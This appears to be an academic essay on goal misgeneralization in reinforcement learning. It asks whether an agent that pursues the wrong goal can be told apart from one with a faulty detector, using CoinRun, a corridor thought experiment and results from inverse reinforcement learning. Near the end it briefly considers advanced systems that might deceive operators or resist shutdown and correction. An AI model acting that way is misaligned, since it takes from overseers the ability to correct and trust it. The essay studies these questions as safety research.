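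Friedl and colleagues assume that an agent is not mistaken about what it observes. Which perceptual failures this excludes depends on what counts as an observation. In their example, an agent answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements, and the wind gauge jams so that it always shows no wind. The agent is right about the reading, but it has to infer the wind itself. If told of the fault, a capable agent stops trusting the gauge and relies on the other measurements.

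If the coin's position is one of the observed variables, the assumption rules out an agent that fails to see the coin. But the CoinRun network receives pixels. It could register every pixel correctly, which would satisfy the assumption, and still not infer that there is a coin on the screen. Similarly, the weather agent could read the gauge correctly and be wrong about the wind.

Friedl and colleagues also draw on a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which implies that an agent close to full robust capability must have a nearly correct model of its environment. An agent with a correct model would know where the coin is. However, the theorem assumes competence under every shift, whereas the definition of goal misgeneralization requires it only in the training conditions and the new ones. The version Friedl and colleagues use also applies only where the agent's decision affects nothing but its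 reward, so it doesn't cover CoinRun, where every jump changes what happens next.

Even without these restrictions, competence at moving right would be weak evidence that the agent can detect coins. If Ũ rewards moving right, the best move is nearly always the same whatever the agent believes about the coin, so we can't infer from its behaviour whether it has any such belief. The coin would matter only if the agent had to be competent by U, and the definition requires that only in training, where the coin was always by the wall and moving right was enough to reach it. The definition therefore requires more skill in pursuing the new goal than the others do, but it doesn't require the agent to be able to detect the old one.

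### A misgeneralizing agent that gets stuck

Some researchers apply the label more loosely than any of these definitions allow. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, presents a method for training policies that are decision trees, which choose each move through a series of yes-or-no tests. A small tree is easy to read, unlike a neural network. In a case study on goal misgeneralization, Marton used PPO to train one on a grid game where the agent must avoid lava and reach a goal. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never changed position.

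The agent solved the training level consistently. Its tree checks for objects in the 3 by 3 area that the agent can see. But the tree had essentially learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty space on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall. When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After retraining with random positions, the new tree identified the goal, and the agent walked into it and solved the changed levels.

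Marton defines goal misgeneralization in the usual way, but getting stuck is one of the two outcomes that Langosco and colleagues counted as capability failures in CoinRun. The tree is a fixed rule that turns the kinds of cells nearby into a move, so it also closely resembles one of their devices. It would probably count as a device under their formal test, which would make this a capability generalization failure.

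In Marton's favour, the agent kept some skill, since it had learned not to step into lava and that rule doesn't depend on where the lava is. "Follow the wall" is also a proxy in the ordinary sense, a rule that led to the goal in training and later stopped doing so. But an agent that gets stuck is not pursuing this proxy competently, as the CoinRun agent does when it crosses a whole level. Shah and colleagues' definition requires the stuck agent to be nearly optimal at some non-trivial task, and it is hard to name one.

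The case is still useful because the tree leaves little to infer. With CoinRun, researchers must infer from attributions and behaviour whether the network detects a moved coin. Here, as Marton describes it, the original policy had no rule for recognizing the goal. This is the clearest example of a missing detector among these cases, yet it is labelled goal misgeneralization, as are agents that may detect the intended object and pass it by.

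### When judging a target is itself a skill

The definitions distinguish having the right goal from being able to reach it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes planning agents in which the two are hard to separate. In these agents, a generator proposes situations to aim for, and an evaluator estimates whether the agent can reach them. The generator sometimes proposes impossible targets. In a game with a sword and a shield, for instance, an agent that has picked up the sword can no longer reach a situation in which it has only the shield. In one experiment, about 3 per cent of the proposed targets were permanently impossible and about 5 per cent were impossible from the agent's current situation.

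An agent that believes in such a target may pursue it with all its skill. Judged by its behaviour, it has the wrong goal, but the cause is a false belief about what it can reach. To judge that correctly in an unfamiliar level, the agent has to know what its abilities allow there. The thesis therefore argues that a more accurate evaluator reduces both kinds of failure, by making the agent better at judging what it can do and less likely to favour a bad target. Adding an evaluator trained on both possible and impossible targets improved the performance of several kinds of planning agent.

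This shows that a failure can meet the behavioural description of a wrong goal and still come from a skill that did not generalize. In these planners, researchers can find this out by comparing the evaluator's estimates with what the agent can actually reach. The CoinRun agent has no separate parts for proposing and judging targets, so it has no such estimates to check, and the planners' failures don't show that its failure has the same cause.

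## Whether behaviour can separate a wrong goal from a faulty detector

Researchers looking inside the CoinRun network have mostly studied its critic, which doesn't choose the moves. Most of what they know about the actor comes from watching the agent play. An invented game, much simpler than CoinRun, makes it easier to see how much they could learn from watching even an unlimited number of levels.

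### Two agents in a corridor

A corridor has a starting square, then squares 1 to 10, and a wall just past square 10. The agent has to jump over pits on the way, and it picks up the coin only by stopping on the coin's square. The coin is always on square 10 in training, but in the test it is equally likely to be on any of the ten squares.

Agent A's goal is the coin, but its detector always places the coin on square 10. Agent B's goal is to be at the wall, and it detects everything correctly.

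| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stop at the coin | Stop at the wall |
| Where it takes the coin to be | Always square 10 | Wherever the coin is |
| Training levels | Gets the coin every time | Gets the coin every time |
| Coin on square 4 | Runs past it to square 10 | Runs past it to square 10 |
| Share of test levels in which it gets the coin | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

A heads for the square where its detector places the coin, and B heads for square 10. A's detector places the coin at square 10 whatever the screen shows, so the two agents make the same move on every screen. Any criterion that researchers calculate from the agents' moves must therefore give the same result for both. For example, both pass the retained-capability criterion because both can still run and jump. Testing on more levels wouldn't distinguish them, and neither would hiding the coin.

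The detector's error can be more complicated than this. As long as the detector makes the same error whenever it receives the same picture, we can describe an agent with perfect detection whose goal is to stop on whatever square d(o) picks out. That goal may be very strange, but this agent will make the same moves as the one with the faulty detector.

If an agent learned from its reward during the test, its behaviour might show whether its goal or its detector was wrong. A would stop on square 10, receive no reward and have reason to distrust its detector, while B would already have what it wanted. The CoinRun agent can't respond to a missing reward because it has no memory and its training is over.

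### What further experiments can reveal

Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which is the task of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why behaviour may not reveal a reward function. Some reward functions differ only in their units or by a constant, so they lead to the same behaviour everywhere. Others lead to the same behaviour in the observed environments but different behaviour elsewhere, which Amin and Singh call experimental unidentifiability.

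In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, slightly less than x. When the walls are moved so that x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that it values y too.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions move the agent between states can remove this kind of uncertainty with few experiments. In each round, the agent chooses between many pairs of states at once, which halves the candidates for its most valued state. The same procedure finds the least valued state. For every other state s, the agent then chooses between staying in s and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. At the α where the agent is indifferent, s is worth αR_min + (1 − α)R_max. The experimenter finds each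 state's α by repeated halving, testing all the states at once. The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. With 1,024 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, 27 experiments are enough.

Moving the coin in CoinRun is an experiment of this kind, since it separates a reward for the coin from a reward for the wall. But Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally for its reward in an environment the experimenter knows, which rules out a faulty detector. If the experimenter offered A a choice between the coin's square and square 10, A would pick square 10. After the full procedure, the experimenter would attribute B's precise reward function to A.

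### Splitting a policy into a reward and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They had people in mind, whose choices systematically depart from their interests. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which maps any reward function to a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

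They assume that the observer knows the whole policy and the environment perfectly, and they put no restrictions on the planner. They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the policy. Observing the agent in more environments need not help, since this planner can output the agent's behaviour in those as well.

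A faulty detector fits inside the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann mention false beliefs among the ways people fall short of rationality, and they define the planner to include all of a person's irrationality and biases. In the corridor, let d(s) be the situation that A takes itself to be in when the real situation is s, and let π*_R be the best policy for R. The two planners are:

p_A(R)(s) = π*_R(d(s))

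p_B(R)(s) = π*_R(s)

With these planners, p_A(coin) = p_B(wall), so A and B are two ways of splitting one policy into a planner and a reward. The corridor example is more troubling than the one in the proof because nobody would propose the proof's planner as an account of a real agent, whereas A's planner would respond sensibly to many different rewards and has only one fault, an ordinary one.

The planner also includes every other skill that could fail, such as route-finding. The theorem is therefore about separating an agent's reward from all its skills together, and it can't help identify which skill failed.

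Predicting what an agent will do next has similar limits. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume an agent that maximizes its reward according to an internal model of the world, and whose beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in training. A meets the second condition, because the coin is on square 10 in training. In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, and its patients then start taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. On a scale from −1 to 1, the AI's preference for one treatment over the other could lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, depending on which internal model it has learned. If the AI instead pursues a proxy that indicates health in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the real measure does, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. With no assumption about how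 the proxy relates to the real measure, every value from −1 to 1 is possible. An observer who doubts both the agent's beliefs and its goal therefore has to make some assumption about them before using its past behaviour to predict what it will do in new situations.

### Whether the simpler description is better

A natural reply is that B is the better description because it is simpler. A's belief that the coin is on square 10 never changes, and all it does is send A there. We can predict the same moves without it by saying that the agent wants to be at the wall. If nothing else in the network uses the belief, it is hard to see what it adds.

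Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity alone can't justify this choice. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that produces them. For any policy π, they define a reward that gives 1 for whichever move π makes and 0 for any other. A planner that always takes the most rewarding next move will then reproduce π. This pair is close to the simplest possible, because every compatible pair must contain enough information to produce π. But it is useless as a description of the corridor agent, because it means only that the agent values each of its steps and jumps for its own sake. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so an agent that hates the wall and always acts against its own interests is about as simple as B.

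These results depend on a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description people would find reasonable is considerably longer than the useless ones, largely because human biases are complicated. A corridor agent has few biases, so its reasonable description may be nearly as short as the useless ones.

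So to favour B, we have to assume that the agent is competent. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation can't supply them. Assuming that an agent's perception works is sensible when it jumps over every pit, but the assumption excludes A without giving any evidence against it, because A also jumps over every pit.

A faulty detector can also be the simpler explanation. Suppose the detector reports the coin correctly on squares 8, 9 and 10, and reports square 10 whenever the coin is anywhere else. To behave the same way, an agent with perfect detection would need a goal such as "stop at the coin if it is on the last three squares, and otherwise at the wall". It is simpler to suppose that the agent wants the coin and can only detect it near the wall. The maze agent trained with cheese in a 5 by 5 region raises much the same problem, although its suspected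 limit is in finding a route, because some of its channels follow the cheese everywhere.

### Looking inside the agents

Researchers could better tell the two agents apart if they could examine their internals. If they changed A's detector to report square 4, A would stop on square 4, whereas B would still go to the wall after the same change to its signal for the coin. The channel swaps in the cheese maze were a test of this kind. Finding an accurate signal for the coin close to where the agent chooses its move would also be strong evidence that the agent is not A, whose only signal for the coin is wrong.

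But researchers would have to decide what each signal stands for. B also needs a signal that marks its target, and changing that signal from 10 to 4 would send B to square 4. So each agent contains a signal that reads 10 and steers the agent. Whether that signal wrongly marks the coin or correctly marks the target depends on what else it does. If it also responded to coins in other settings, it would look like a coin detector. In CoinRun's training levels, where the coin and the wall always appear together, a signal for one would be very hard to tell from a signal for the other.

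Even a complete account of A's internals wouldn't settle whether it has a goal failure or a capability failure, because that depends on which objective we judge it by. Hubinger's *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020) calls an agent capability robust if it performs well on its behavioural objective in new conditions. A's behavioural objective is to reach the wall, so A is capability robust by this definition. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a forum post that responds to Hubinger, considers using the agent's internal objective instead, so that robustness would mean skill at achieving that objective. A's internal objective is to get the coin, and it misses nine coins out of ten. A would therefore have a goal failure on Hubinger's definition and a capability failure on the alternative.

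### When one network does both jobs

A and B have separate parts for detecting things and valuing them only because the example was set up that way. CoinRun training has no stage that builds a detector separately from a goal. A commenter in *refactoring alignment attempt 2*, a forum discussion about how to divide the alignment problem into parts, suggests that each part should involve only a few components of the system, and ideally one. By that standard, dividing failures into detection and valuation makes little sense for a network whose components do both. "It wants the coin but is wrong about where it is" and "it wants the wall" may then describe the same fact. This seemed true of the maze agents that found their target through one colour channel.

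This reply is stronger for some networks than for others. In the cheese agent, detection is at least partly separate, carried out in the channels that track the cheese. Two descriptions that match on every move can also differ on what would change the agent's behaviour. If repairing something recognizable as a detector would send the agent to the coin, A's description includes a fact that B's leaves out.

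### The comparison with image classifiers

Langosco and colleagues concede that failures of capability and of goals are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. They illustrate this with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute these errors to patterns that predict the label well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people. On this view, the classifier is using a real regularity in its data. To test this, they altered pictures to carry the brittle patterns of another class, labelled them as that class, and trained a new classifier on them. The new classifier could still classify ordinary pictures, so those patterns must have been useful for classifying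 them.

Later papers complicate this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the brittle patterns are, arguing that if they were useful, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular network's weights rather than using such patterns directly. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many brittle patterns are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a cat's whiskers. A classifier that relies on whiskers has learned something about cats, so it is neither simply malfunctioning nor following a meaningless pattern.

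The wall in CoinRun is a feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, because it predicted the reward in every training level. But this doesn't separate A from B, since A's detector and B's goal both rely on the same regularity. The dispute over classifiers is mainly about whether an error comes from the data or from one network's weights. We could settle that question without learning whether an agent misperceives the coin or doesn't value it.

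Langosco and colleagues think that reinforcement learning makes the distinction easier to draw, and they are right in one respect. A classifier gives each picture one label, and a wrong label looks the same whatever caused it. The CoinRun agent makes a long series of moves, and its dodging and jumping show that it hasn't lost those skills.

Their stronger claim is that reinforcement learning allows a formal distinction between capabilities and goals, which they roughly equate with understanding the environment's dynamics and its reward function. Agent A understands both, since it knows how to cross the corridor and knows that the coin earns the reward. Its only mistake is about where the coin is, which belongs in neither category. Designers write the dynamics and the reward as separate functions, but training doesn't necessarily reproduce that separation in the network. The distinction would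 be much easier to apply to an agent built from a reward function its designers wrote and a detector they trained separately, because they could test the detector alone.

### How dangerous a faulty detector is

Langosco and colleagues write that the only risks from capability failures are accidents due to incompetence. This is plausible for an agent that gets stuck or moves at random, but not for A, which reaches the wrong place as reliably as B does. If an agent could do serious damage at square 10, A and B would do the same damage with the same skill, and both would become more dangerous as they got better at overcoming obstacles.

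Langosco and colleagues can reply that A isn't a capability failure on their definition, because it still acts competently. That is consistent, but it limits their reassurance to agents that break down. Someone who calls the CoinRun agent's failure one of capability because they think it has a perceptual problem can't conclude that agents like it would cause nothing worse than accidents.

The label could matter more for systems able to reflect on their own mistakes. Langosco and colleagues worry that an advanced system with the wrong goal might deceive its operators or prevent them from shutting it down. An advanced version of A would have a reason to accept a repair to its detector, because it would then get more coins, but an advanced version of B would have no such reason to accept a change to its goal. A might still resist an operator who tried to keep it away from square 10, because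 it would believe the coin was there. These systems are hypothetical, unlike the CoinRun agent, which has no concept of an operator.

### What would fix each agent

Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal outside the training conditions if those conditions fit two sufficiently different goals and the training method favours none of the agents that perform optimally in them. B is such an agent. A and B earn the same reward, so a method that favours neither could just as easily produce A.

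Varied training should help with both problems. When the coin is on a random square in some of the training levels, A's detector and B's goal each reduce the agent's reward, and training will tend to change whichever is responsible. Designers who can provide such levels don't need to know which agent they have. Langosco and colleagues got an improvement by moving 2 per cent of the coins, but this result is consistent with either agent.

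Repairing the detector would help only A, which would go from getting one coin in ten to getting all of them. B can already see the coins and would go on ignoring them. If designers can't foresee or reproduce the conditions in which the agent will work, they can't vary the training to cover them, so they do need to know which problem they have.

Telling an agent which reward its designers intended may help A as well as B, even though A already has the right goal, because in practice it is hard to repair the goal separately from the detector. In ACE, the method that Armstrong and colleagues tested on CoinRun, a person chooses between two candidate reward functions that take the last two frames of the game as input. A function that gives a high score when the agent has reached the coin has to recognize that event in the frames, so choosing it gives the agent both a goal and part of a detector.
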